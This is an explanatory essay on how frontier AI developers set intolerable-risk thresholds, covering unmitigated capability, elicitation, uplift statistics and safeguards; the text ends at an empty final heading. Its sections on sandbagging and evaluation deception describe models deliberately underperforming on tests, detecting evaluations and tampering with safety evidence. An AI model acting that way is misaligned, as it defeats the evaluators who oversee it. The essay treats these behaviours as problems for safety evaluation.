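# Safeguards, Deployment Context and Residual Risk in Setting Intolerable-Risk Thresholds for AI

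## What an intolerable-risk threshold is and what may enter it

An intolerable-risk threshold for artificial intelligence is a line, set in advance, beyond which a company or government considers the risk from an AI model unacceptable unless it is adequately reduced. These thresholds apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and cover dangers such as help with building a biological or chemical weapon, attacks on critical computer systems, and AI that acts outside human control. Developers publish their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they look for severe risks and what they will do about them. Anthropic and OpenAI published early frameworks in late 2023. More than a dozen leading firms had followed by June 2025, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey from the Frontier Model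 Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong.

The danger from a model also depends on things outside it. A developer can add safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance or scale of harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, or watching accounts for signs of abuse. The danger also depends on the deployment context, meaning who can use the model, through what access, with which tools and for what purpose. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards and context. People who write thresholds disagree about whether the threshold itself should account for safeguards and context, or whether these should be considered only after a model has crossed it. The international text that many developers have signed permits either approach.

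### The Seoul commitments

That text is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. The UK government, which announced them jointly with the Republic of Korea, counted sixteen companies as initial signatories. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai.

In paragraph II, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces from the official version, the companies commit to setting thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Without that condition, nobody could release a model that reached the threshold, whereas the actual wording lets a developer release it after mitigating the risks adequately. The commitments do not define "adequately".

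Paragraph IV comes closest to setting a test. Once a model's risks meet or exceed the threshold, the companies are to continue "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If no mitigation can achieve that, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all. The companies make this assessment themselves, and no outside body has to agree with it.

The Seoul commitments use the word "threshold" for two different comparisons. Under paragraph II, a company asks whether the model's risk would be intolerable without mitigations. Under paragraph IV, it compares the risk that remains after mitigations with the same threshold. This makes sense if the threshold is an amount of risk, because safeguards lower risk. It makes much less sense if the threshold is a capability. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen can still do so after its developer adds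 a filter; the filter changes who gets the guidance and how often. A company with a capability threshold therefore needs a further criterion for how much remaining risk is low enough, and the Seoul commitments leave that criterion to the company.

A footnote to the word "thresholds" in the Seoul commitments, as reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, allows thresholds to be based on model capabilities, estimates of risk, implemented safeguards, deployment contexts "and/or other relevant risk factors". A company may therefore build its threshold from capabilities alone, or from all four named inputs. Paragraph I is firmer about risk assessments, which "should consider" capabilities, the context of development and deployment, and how well the mitigations work. So a signatory ought to look at safeguards and context when it assesses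 a model, but may leave them out of its threshold. Most of the later disagreement is about whether to include them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), for instance, would keep guardrails out of some thresholds, which the Seoul text permits.

The same footnote also contains a competing requirement, that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Capabilities meet this requirement fairly well because governments and other outsiders can run their own tests, a point made at a 2025 expert meeting summarised in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. It is much harder for them to see how well a company's filters work or what its customers are doing. Each additional input brings a threshold closer to the actual danger but makes it harder for anyone except the developer to establish a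 breach. Companies' safety frameworks help less than they could. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve of them, found that discretionary language limits what regulators can verify, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on the involvement of internal audit.

### Risk, and three ways to draw a line

Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this definition from international standards. A risk threshold therefore limits likelihood and severity together. The paper's example is a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

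Older industries already use numerical risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats the risk of a member of the public dying as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing which risks they cover. American regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. The number more than tripled, but the total permitted risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million. The time period also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit AI companies because it matches the business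 cycle, but they add that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, and a harm in the third year would fall outside that period.

A capability threshold is defined by something that a model can do or help someone do. The example in the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) is a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. Companies use this type of threshold more than any other. It is practical because evaluators can test for the ability without estimating how many people would abuse it. However, capability thresholds leave out the likelihood of harm. They do not account for how many malicious people have the model, how competent they are or how well society has prepared, all of which affect how much harm a dangerous ability causes. Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly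 to decide where to set capability thresholds.

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk, and puts extra duties on their providers. A US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, set a threshold of 10^26 for notifying the government. Compute is easy to measure, and developers know the figure roughly before training starts. But it is only an indirect indicator of harm, because a small model may have a dangerous ability and a large one may have none. Compute thresholds are therefore better suited to selecting models for closer examination than to determining that a risk is intolerable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* relies on the legal compute thresholds, but the company's own framework for severe risks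 does not depend on them.

Some developers instead start from the outcomes they want to prevent, describe scenarios that lead to them, and test whether a model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. This approach falls between a capability threshold and a risk threshold, since it fixes the severity but leaves the likelihood to judgement.

### What triggers precautions and what permits release

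When a model crosses a critical threshold, that is usually a reason to strengthen its safeguards rather than withhold it. Most frameworks separate the trigger for stronger safeguards from the decision to proceed, and the Frontier Model Forum names a threshold for each. A model reaches an *enabling capability threshold* when its abilities could lead to extreme harm if it were deployed without additional safeguards. Reaching this threshold triggers closer assessment and stronger protection. An *acceptable development or deployment threshold*, also known as a residual risk threshold, determines whether the developer may proceed after adding those safeguards. The first threshold depends mostly on the model, while the second also accounts for the expected effect of the safeguards and the resilience of the society that receives the model.

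OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, follows this structure. Its thresholds mark when models have become capable enough to pose a real risk of severe harm, and the company commits not to deploy such models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" that risk. The capability thresholds are specific enough to test, but permission to deploy depends on what counts as "sufficiently". Amazon similarly asks whether safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks", and a draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asked providers to state when insufficient mitigation would stop a model. Google DeepMind (2025) pairs its critical capability levels with "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", which at least makes clear that accepting the remaining risk is a separate decision.

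OpenAI's Astra model shows that "Critical" does not mean "intolerable" in the company's framework. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. The designation required stronger safeguards, which the company presented as the route to a release. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

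Confusion is easy because "capability threshold" has no accepted definition, as the OECD summary notes. Some people mean a capability together with the mitigations it calls for, while others mean the capability alone and treat mitigation as the response. Two companies can therefore both report that a model is "below the threshold" when one has tested the bare model and the other has counted its filters. The timing of mitigations also varies. Google DeepMind applies some before a model reaches a critical level. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a late-2026 OpenAI proposal that would have developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they advance past each capability threshold. Under that rule, a developer would need permission to cross each threshold.

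### From measurement to decision

A little notation keeps the steps apart. Let R(c, s, d) be the risk from a model with capability c, under safeguards s, in deployment context d. Let T be the risk tolerance, the amount of risk that the decision-maker is willing to accept. With the severity of the harm held fixed, both are likelihoods per year, and the condition for release is

R(c, s, d) ≤ T.

Evaluators first measure the model's capability, c, and compare it with the capability threshold. If the model falls short, ordinary precautions are enough. If it reaches the threshold, the developer chooses safeguards, s, and tests how well they hold up. The developer then estimates the residual risk, R(c, s, d), for the particular release it plans and compares the estimate with T. If the estimate is too high, the developer can strengthen s, narrow d to fewer or better-known users, and estimate again.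 If no combination brings the risk down to T, the Seoul promise not to deploy applies.

According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group receives one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

Mistakes at the start of this chain are worse than later ones. The group that reviews the residual risk may notice if evaluators have overrated a safeguard. But if evaluators underrate c, the model is never judged to have reached the threshold, so nobody designs the safeguards or estimates the residual risk.

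An invented example puts numbers on the symbols. None of them describes a real model, and nobody could supply such numbers for a real one with much confidence, because estimates of AI risk rest largely on modelling and expert opinion. Take as the harm an attack that kills more than 1,000 people, which is one of the marks of a catastrophic event in the UK's National Risk Register. The invented tolerance T is 1 in 10,000 a year. There are 50 serious attempts a year, and everyone who makes one has the model. The model adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance that any single attempt succeeds. Without safeguards, which s = 0 will stand for, the added risk is

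R(c, 0, d) = 50 × 1/10,000 = 0.005 a year = 50 T.

That is one additional successful attack every 200 years on average, against a tolerance of one every 10,000 years. (Multiplying slightly overstates the chance of at least one success in a year, but at these sizes the difference is negligible.)

The invented T is not strict. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for the transport of dangerous substances that treats 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable, the same level as T, and 1 in a million as acceptable. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels sets the unacceptable level at 1 in a billion. The invented model exceeds T by a factor of 50 but would exceed the Swiss limit by a factor of five million, and measuring the model cannot settle which standard is right.

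The example also shows how a risk threshold turns into a capability threshold. With 50 attempts a year and no safeguards, risk stays within T only if the model adds no more than 2 in a million to each attempt's chance of success. An evaluator could not test for that directly. Even an addition of 1 in 10,000 would produce, on average, only one extra success in 10,000 trials, and nobody will run that many trials of a mass-casualty attack. Developers therefore test for abilities they can observe, such as giving usable instructions, and use judgement to decide how those abilities relate to risk. That judgement includes a guess about context, such as the number of attempts a year, whether or not anyone writes it down. With 5 attempts a year instead of 50, the model could add 20 in a million to each and risk would still stay within T.

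To release the hypothetical model, its developer must remove at least 98 per cent of the unprotected risk by blocking the model's help, keeping the model away from people who would attempt an attack, or both. The required reduction rises with the model's capability. If the model added 1 in 1,000 to each attempt's chance of success, it would be 99.8 per cent.

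## Capability without safeguards: definition and measurement

In the invented example, the developer's requirement to remove 98 per cent of the risk is correct only if its evaluators measured c correctly, which means testing the model with its safeguards off. Suppose they test the version that customers will use, which refuses 99 of every 100 dangerous requests. If the model's usefulness to attackers falls in proportion, it will appear to add 1 in a million to each attempt's chance of success, compared with 1 in 10,000 without safeguards. The calculated risk would then be half of T, even if attackers could easily get past the refusals.

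Unmitigated capability is what a model can do once evaluators have removed or switched off its safeguards and fully drawn out its abilities. Evaluators draw out abilities, a process they call elicitation, by adding better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. They can always add more, so two evaluators can both report a result "without safeguards" after doing very different amounts of elicitation.

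### Three grades of effort

The least demanding grade removes only the refusals. The developer prepares a version of the model that answers dangerous questions as readily as harmless ones, and turns off any separate filters. Evaluators then learn roughly what the model would tell someone who had found a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safety training. But they ask only plain questions, and a determined attacker would do more than that.

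A more demanding grade adds the best available tools and scaffolding. Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it work in steps, for instance by searching the web, running code or checking its output. A model that cannot exploit a software flaw in a single reply may succeed if it can run its code, read the error message and try another fifty times.

The most demanding grade adds training on the dangerous subject, such as fine-tuning on specialist papers or solved hacking exercises. An attacker can do this only with the model's weights or through a fine-tuning service that doesn't block such training.

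The choice of grade affects which safeguards a developer thinks it needs. In the invented example, an evaluator who stopped at plain questions might find that the model adds 1 in 100,000 to each attempt's chance of success instead of 1 in 10,000. The unprotected risk would then appear to be 5 T, and safeguards that removed 80 per cent of it would seem sufficient but would actually leave 10 T.

### OpenAI's method

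The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still described in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach, calls for evaluations that approximate the full capability that the adversary in the company's threat model could extract. OpenAI instructs evaluators to use the most capable system settings, the best scaffolds available at the time, and a version of the model with a negligible rate of safety refusals on the dangerous tests. It notes that this may require a separate variant.

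How much effort evaluators should put into eliciting a model's capabilities depends on the access OpenAI expects attackers to have. Removing refusals and adding tools are standard. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, evaluators should also fine-tune the model, as OpenAI did in its worst-case testing of gpt-oss, an open-weights model. If OpenAI later enables fine-tuning for an existing model or publishes its weights, and the old capabilities report no longer applies, the model is again subject to testing.

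OpenAI reads the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound. The reason is easy to see in symbols. Let m(e) be the model's score under elicitation method e, and let A be the set of methods open to an attacker. Then

c = the largest m(e) over all e in A.

Evaluators who try only some of the methods in A can get a score as high as c but no higher, apart from random error in the tests. The gap between their best score and c may widen after release, because A grows whenever somebody publishes a better scaffold. OpenAI says it will watch for such advances and reassess its evaluations as needed. Evaluators can also overestimate c by using a method outside A, such as fine-tuning a model whose weights no attacker will have. Matching their effort to the attacker's guards against both errors, but they must guess what attackers can do.

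OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every covered model. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages of creating a threat, from the first idea to release, and include practical matters such as troubleshooting laboratory work. When the automated results need confirmation, the company can order "deep dives", which may include expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to bring out dangerous behaviour) or laboratory studies. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, based on all the evidence rather than the automated scores alone.

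OpenAI formerly ran the same capability tests again on the safeguarded model, and dropped the practice as flawed.

### How Google DeepMind and Anthropic word it

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation METR, reports that every policy METR examined for the August 2024 edition used capability thresholds. Companies differ more in how clearly they exclude safeguards from those thresholds.

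Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) defines critical capability levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". The company tests models against these levels in what it calls an inherent risk assessment, then considers the effect of its mitigations separately. Yet the document's overview describes the levels as dangerous "without *additional* mitigations" (emphasis added), and the Frontier Model Forum uses almost the same phrase for the industry as a whole. Read literally, this wording could allow a model trained to refuse dangerous requests to be tested with those refusals in place, because they are already part of the model. Google DeepMind probably does not intend that reading, but it does not rule it out by specifying that a version of the model without refusals be tested.

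Google DeepMind says it seeks to elicit a model's capabilities with suitable scaffolding, inference compute (computing power that lets a model work longer on an answer) and "other augmentations". It aims to assess the systems that people will *likely* build with the model. OpenAI states a stricter target, the high end of what attackers would achieve. Google DeepMind concedes that other actors may put far more effort into eliciting a capability than the company puts into testing for it, so it asks for conservative evaluations. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, so that a model does not pass a level unnoticed between rounds of testing.

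Google makes an exception for the ability to speed up AI research. Outsiders are unlikely to try much harder than Google to speed up this research, so the company may also use its own progress as evidence. One of its levels for AI research requires that the model "has been used" to accelerate development, which evaluators can establish only by looking at actual use.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) contains no equivalent of "absent mitigation measures". Its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons refers to AI systems "with the ability to significantly help" people with basic technical training. The layout makes it reasonably clear that this means ability before mitigations, since the thresholds are in one column of a table and the mitigations they call for are in the next two. But Anthropic heads the first column "Capability or usage threshold",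 and one of its entries covers misaligned systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Reliance and access depend on how a system is deployed, so testing it with safeguards removed and scaffolds added would not show whether it meets that description.

Anthropic has also become less specific about how much effort elicitation requires. Its first policy, of 2023, called for evaluators to spend 1 per cent of compute on elicitation. The 2024 revision replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort expected of potential adversaries, because Anthropic had found that specific methods go out of date. The main text of version 3.4 has no rule on elicitation. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and promises to publish its evaluations and their results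 in periodic Risk Reports. Outsiders therefore have to work out from each report which grade of capability the company measured, and they lose the benefit of a rule fixed in advance, which is harder to relax when a launch is near.

A company can fall short of its own rule. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). These included best-of-N, which means generating several answers and keeping the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking the model to work through a problem step by step. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underrated its models was low, but both techniques required few resources and any attacker could have used them. The review also found that one round of evaluations had finished three days late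 because staff were refining their elicitation. Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six.

### Measuring uplift

All three companies define their lower thresholds for biological weapons by how much a model would help a person. OpenAI refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and Google DeepMind to uplift for actors with low to medium resources. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with a stated comparison, such as internet search. A test that only asks the model questions cannot measure uplift, because the model may give an excellent answer that a novice cannot follow, or a mediocre one that supplies the single step the novice was missing.

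An uplift study works like a medical trial. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers in the threat model, such as students with some biology but no laboratory experience, and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups attempt the same task in the same amount of time. One group has the comparison tools, usually the internet, and the other has those tools plus the model. Experts mark the work without knowing which group each participant was in, and the difference between the groups' average marks is the estimated uplift. To measure *unmitigated* uplift, the researchers must supply a version of the model that does not refuse requests. They should also give participants good scaffolding, since a novice with an afternoon to learn the system will get less from it than an attacker with months.

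An uplift study measures the danger only indirectly, because its task has to be a safe substitute, such as a written plan or laboratory work with a harmless organism, and its volunteers differ from people who want to commit mass murder. The result also depends on which tools the control group has, and giving that group an older AI model will usually shrink the measured uplift.

Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" do not specify how much uplift is too much. Raman and colleagues recommend that evaluators distinguish minimal from substantial increases in risk by comparing them with suitable base cases, and that thresholds include a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. A company that follows this advice still has to choose a numerical threshold and decide which statistic to compare with it.

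### The mean or the upper bound

Take an invented study in which 38 people work with a model and 38 without it. Experts mark their plans out of 100, and marks within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. The group with the model scores 12 points higher on average. The standard error of that difference is

20 × √(2/38) ≈ 4.6 points,

which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 ± 9, or 3 to 21 points. Suppose the developer has set its capability threshold at an uplift of 20 points. If the rule is that the mean must stay below 20, the model passes with room to spare. If the upper bound must stay below 20, the model fails. The evidence is identical in both cases.

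If the true uplift is exactly 20 points, the model should count as having reached the threshold. The mean rule would still clear it in half of studies this size, compared with about one in forty under the upper-bound rule. But if the true uplift is 12 points, well below the threshold, the upper-bound rule would still stop the model nearly six times in ten. A developer whose model is wrongly stopped has to add safeguards and accept some delay, whereas a wrongly cleared model is released without those safeguards. For harms on the scale of the running example, the upper bound seems the better choice.

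The upper-bound rule also gives developers a better incentive than the mean rule, which does not penalize small, sloppy studies. Because uncertainty counts against the model, a developer that believes its model is safe has a reason to pay for a larger study. In the invented case, the study would not need to be much larger. With 49 people in each group and the same average difference, the upper bound would fall just below 20 and the verdict would change.

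Company decisions sometimes resemble the upper-bound rule, but without the statistics. In August 2026, a month before it placed Astra at its Critical level, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out capabilities at that level in the model. Google DeepMind uses a similar test to define one of its lower levels, which a model reaches when the company "cannot rule out" that, without further mitigations, the model would significantly undermine human control. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let a model keep its existing safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

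Such rules become harder to satisfy as models improve, and companies then feel pressure to rely on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had earlier promised to do for models of that strength, and so in effect took some of the precautions that crossing the threshold would have required.

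### When the dangerous material was never in the training data

The definition of unmitigated capability assumes that evaluators can tell a safeguard from a lack of ability. Training-data filtering makes this difficult. A developer can remove documents on a topic such as enhancing pathogens before it trains the model. The model then does badly on questions about that topic, and evaluators have no refusal behavior to disable.

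OpenAI's framework lists training-data filtering as a possible safeguard, along with "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a model after training. But its capability tests call for a version of the model with negligible refusals, and removing refusals does not restore the knowledge that filtering kept out. A filtered model could therefore score below the threshold because of something OpenAI classes as a safeguard. Nobody would then have to report on the model's safeguards or show that the filtering holds up against an attacker. Google DeepMind does not mention filtering among its examples of mitigations, which suggests that its tests would also record a filtered model as simply less capable.

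The best-known experiment on this question is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, over ten times more than models with existing protections added after training. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool.

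The measured capability depends on the grade of effort. If evaluators rely on further training, the gap in the filtered model's knowledge looks like a real lack of capability, at least up to the amount of training in the experiment. Part of the ability returns if they give the model a search tool and the right documents. The models were also small by 2026 standards, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a frontier model could work out some of the missing material from ordinary biology.

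Whether filtering counts as a safeguard should depend on the attacker's set of methods, A. If an attacker in the planned release could restore what filtering removed, the filtering is a safeguard, and evaluators should restore the missing material before they measure c. Otherwise, the filtering counts as lower capability. For a model behind a company's interface, this means testing the filtered version with search and with relevant documents in the prompt. For open weights, it also means making a serious attempt at further training. Under this rule, the same filtered model may have a lower unmitigated capability in one release than in another. That is awkward, but it seems preferable to giving the developer full credit for a gap that an attacker could fill in an afternoon.

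### When a model underperforms on purpose

Every method described so far assumes that the model performs as well as it can. But a model may do worse in a test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators can see a refusal in the transcript, but they would record a deliberately wrong answer as low capability, because it looks the same as a mistake the model could not avoid.

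The statistics of an uplift study do not correct for a model that withholds help from some participants. Suppose that in the invented study the model fully helped 60 per cent of the participants who had access to it and did not help the rest. An average uplift of 12 would then mean an uplift of 20 among those it helped, which is exactly the threshold. A study four times as large would make matters worse. The interval would narrow to roughly 7.5 to 16.5, and even the upper-bound rule would clear the model, because a larger study reduces sampling error but not the downward bias from withheld help.

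OpenAI lists two possible responses to finding that a model can and does sandbag. Its evaluators can adopt an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging, or they can use a conservative upper bound on the results that the model did not sandbag. In the invented study, the second response would mean judging the model by the 20 points and the uncertainty above them. That works only if evaluators can tell which results those are, and a competent sandbagger would make this hard. Further training may help because it rewards the model for correct answers, which can bring out an ability that prompting did not. Evaluators therefore have a reason to use the most demanding grade of elicitation in some tests, even when no attacker will be able to fine-tune the model.

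Companies differ in how they prepare for models that can detect tests and hide their abilities. Google DeepMind tests for situational awareness, a model's ability to discover and use details of its own setting, which it would need to tell a test from real use. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers analyse carefully whether AI systems have tampered with the safety evidence. Raman and colleagues treat evaluation deception as a risk that affects the others, and devote one of their three case studies to it. If a model can hide its abilities, a low score on a weapons test is weak evidence that it lacks them, and the developer has little reason to place it below the threshold.

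## The argument for setting the threshold on capability without safeguards

Raman and colleagues, writing for a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend that some "intolerable risk thresholds should not factor in model guardrails" or other measures that limit what a model will do. A developer might reasonably object that it never offers customers the model without safeguards, but Raman and colleagues answer that the safeguards may not hold. When they wrote, in February 2025, they considered virtually all guardrails inadequate or unreliable, because attackers could easily get past them with jailbreaks or remove them by fine-tuning.

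They limit this advice to some thresholds and give no rule for choosing which. Their threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons does not mention safeguards. A model reaches it if it is substantially more useful for malicious work on such weapons than baseline sources such as scientific literature and technical manuals. Their threshold for economic disruption does count mitigations, because it covers systems that could displace many jobs without measures such as basic income plans. These examples would fit a rule that leaves safeguards out when a single failure could kill many people, and counts them when the harm builds slowly enough for governments to respond.

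For models with open weights, Raman and colleagues would set the threshold well below the ability of a human expert, perhaps halfway to that level. They thought Anthropic left too small a margin by defining its own red line for these weapons as expert-level ability. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw the model. Other people can then improve it by fine-tuning, and more of them can afford to do so as computing power gets cheaper.

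They also suggest starting with the risks against which society has few workable defences. Physical protection against a biological attack is often slower and more expensive to provide than a software patch, so they would set a bright-line threshold earlier for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. However, the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level reached it in cybersecurity. They would consider society's defences when deciding which thresholds to set first, but would set some of those thresholds without counting the model's own safeguards. This is defensible because a vaccine stockpile still works after someone steals a model's weights, whereas the model's refusals may not.

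The wider case for thresholds based on unmitigated capability rests on five premises, and some of them support a much narrower conclusion than others.

### Safeguards are unreliable

If a determined person can get past a safeguard, a threshold that assumes the safeguard fully works will understate the danger. Raman and colleagues cite research from 2022 to 2024 to show that safeguards can be bypassed, and they add the qualification "at least at this point in time". A critic can therefore accept their evidence and still reject the rule today. Safeguards have improved in at least one respect since early 2025. The training-data filtering described above resists hostile retraining much better than earlier protections did, and each result of this kind weakens the general premise that safeguards can be bypassed.

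Raman and colleagues leave room for such progress by calling for highly conservative thresholds that can change in response to rigorous assessments and "robust mitigation". A defender of the rule can also claim, more modestly, that developers cannot tell before release which safeguards will hold. A red team that fails to break a filter has shown only that its own attacks fail. After release, many more people will try for much longer, and they will share what works.

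In this modest form, the premise puts the burden of proof on the developer. It justifies giving no credit to an untested safeguard, but not ignoring one that has withstood serious attempts to break it.

### Safeguards can disappear while the capability stays

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or account monitoring, and can then train away its refusals. A customer with access to a fine-tuning service may be able to weaken the refusals without stealing anything. The developer may also loosen its safeguards, perhaps because they annoy paying customers. Company policies change quickly, as Anthropic's successive rules on elicitation show. Those rules are not safeguards, but they suggest that a developer may well drop a published commitment while stolen copies of its model still exist.

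One objection is that this premise treats theft as certain when it is only possible. A developer can also withdraw a model that it hosts itself, and the public then loses the capability along with the safeguards. Thieves can steal a model that its developer never released, so a threshold that governs only release would not prevent such thefts.

A better approach is to count the loss of safeguards by its likelihood. Let ℓ be the share of the unprotected risk that remains while the safeguards work, and let q be the chance that they fail completely for the year. The expected risk is then

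[(1 − q)ℓ + q] × R(c, 0, d).

In the invented example, where the unprotected risk is 50 T, safeguards that leave 1 per cent of it bring the risk down to 0.5 T if they never fail. A 1 per cent chance of complete loss raises the total to almost exactly T, and a 2 per cent chance raises it to about 1.5 T. Even perfect safeguards would be insufficient if q exceeded 2 per cent. (The sum assumes that the same people make the same number of attempts with the stolen or altered model.)

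The objection is therefore right about the form of the calculation, but capability still has a special role in it. If the model were ten times more helpful to attackers, the greatest acceptable q would fall to 0.2 per cent, however good the filters were. At some level of capability, no developer could credibly show that its security and its future policies were reliable enough. That is a reason to set a ceiling on unmitigated capability, although where to set it depends on estimates of q that are hard to defend.

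### Capability is easier to measure than protection

Capability measures avoid the compounding uncertainties of likelihood estimates, which Raman and colleagues give as a reason company frameworks rely on them. They themselves recommend combining several criteria where a single one is hard to quantify. Suppose risk is the number of attempts, multiplied by what the model adds to each attempt's chance of success, multiplied by ℓ, the share of risk that remains after safeguards. If a developer underestimates both the model's help and ℓ by a factor of three, it underestimates the risk by a factor of nine. Leaving safeguards out sets ℓ to 1, its highest possible value as long as the safeguards do no harm, so the developer can no longer underestimate ℓ.

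That argument does not show that evaluators measure capability well. A capability test finds only what the evaluators elicit, and a safeguard test finds only the attacks the red team thought of, so both can make a model look safer than it is. Raman and colleagues note that further training may fail to bring out an ability if the model resists the training, if the training examples are too few or too alike, or if the model completes the test task by a route the examples did not cover.

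Testing one model at a time can also miss risks that arise when people combine models. Raman and colleagues cite work in which a group of open-source models outperformed single fine-tuned models on various tasks. A general model might fall below a threshold when tested alone but exceed it when paired with a specialised biology tool.

Defenders can reply that capability results stay valid for longer. A released model's weights do not change unless somebody retrains them, but the strength of its safeguards may change whenever the developer adjusts a filter or an attacker publishes a new jailbreak. Outside evaluators can also repeat a capability test if the developer gives them a version that does not refuse requests. This reply is persuasive for models that cooperate with their evaluators, but the advantage may disappear if models can hide their abilities. Raman and colleagues therefore propose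 a separate threshold for a model that can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators.

### A trigger that assumes safeguards prompts nobody to build them

In most frameworks, crossing a capability threshold obliges a developer to strengthen its safeguards. If evaluators test the model with a filter already running, the model may stay below the threshold only because the filter works. The framework would then not require the developer to test the filter against attackers, or even to keep it, although the result depended on it.

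Developers would still have an incentive to build safeguards if the threshold counted them, because safeguards would help them stay below it. But a developer needs to measure the model's capability without safeguards to know how effective the safeguards must be, and a rule that rewards only a low score gives it little reason to find out how the score would change if someone attacked the safeguards.

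This premise is the hardest to fault, but it is narrow. It shows that safeguards should be left out of the test that triggers them, but not that the developer should also ignore them when deciding whether to release the model.

### Uncertainty calls for a margin

Raman and colleagues would generally act when a model reaches a "substantial" level of danger, rather than waiting for a "severe" one. Similarly, they argue that an AI system's ability to copy itself can be a red line, but that the threshold should come several levels earlier. Leaving safeguards out of the assessment adds to this safety margin, because any safeguard that works makes the model safer than it was assessed to be.

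They also warn against margins so wide that any detectable increase in capability counts as intolerable. Such a rule would punish developers for building sensitive tests. Their example of a detectable but minor effect is a 10 per cent improvement on a single measure, such as accuracy. They would treat it as a reason to investigate further and invest in mitigation early.

Safety margins multiply when they are combined. Suppose a developer ignores safeguards that remove 90 per cent of the risk, sets its threshold at half the dangerous level, and compares that threshold with the upper end of its estimate. If risk rises in proportion to capability, the first two choices alone make the rule 20 times stricter than it looks, and nobody has decided that 20 is the right number. Each choice guards against a different error, so the developer may be right to make all three, but it should state their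 combined effect.

What "halfway to human expert" means also depends on the scale. In a hypothetical test where novices succeed once in 10,000 attempts and experts once in 100, the average is about 1 in 200. On a scale that counts each tenfold improvement as an equal step, the midpoint is 1 in 1,000. The second threshold is five times stricter, and Raman and colleagues do not say which scale they mean.

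### Capability is not harm

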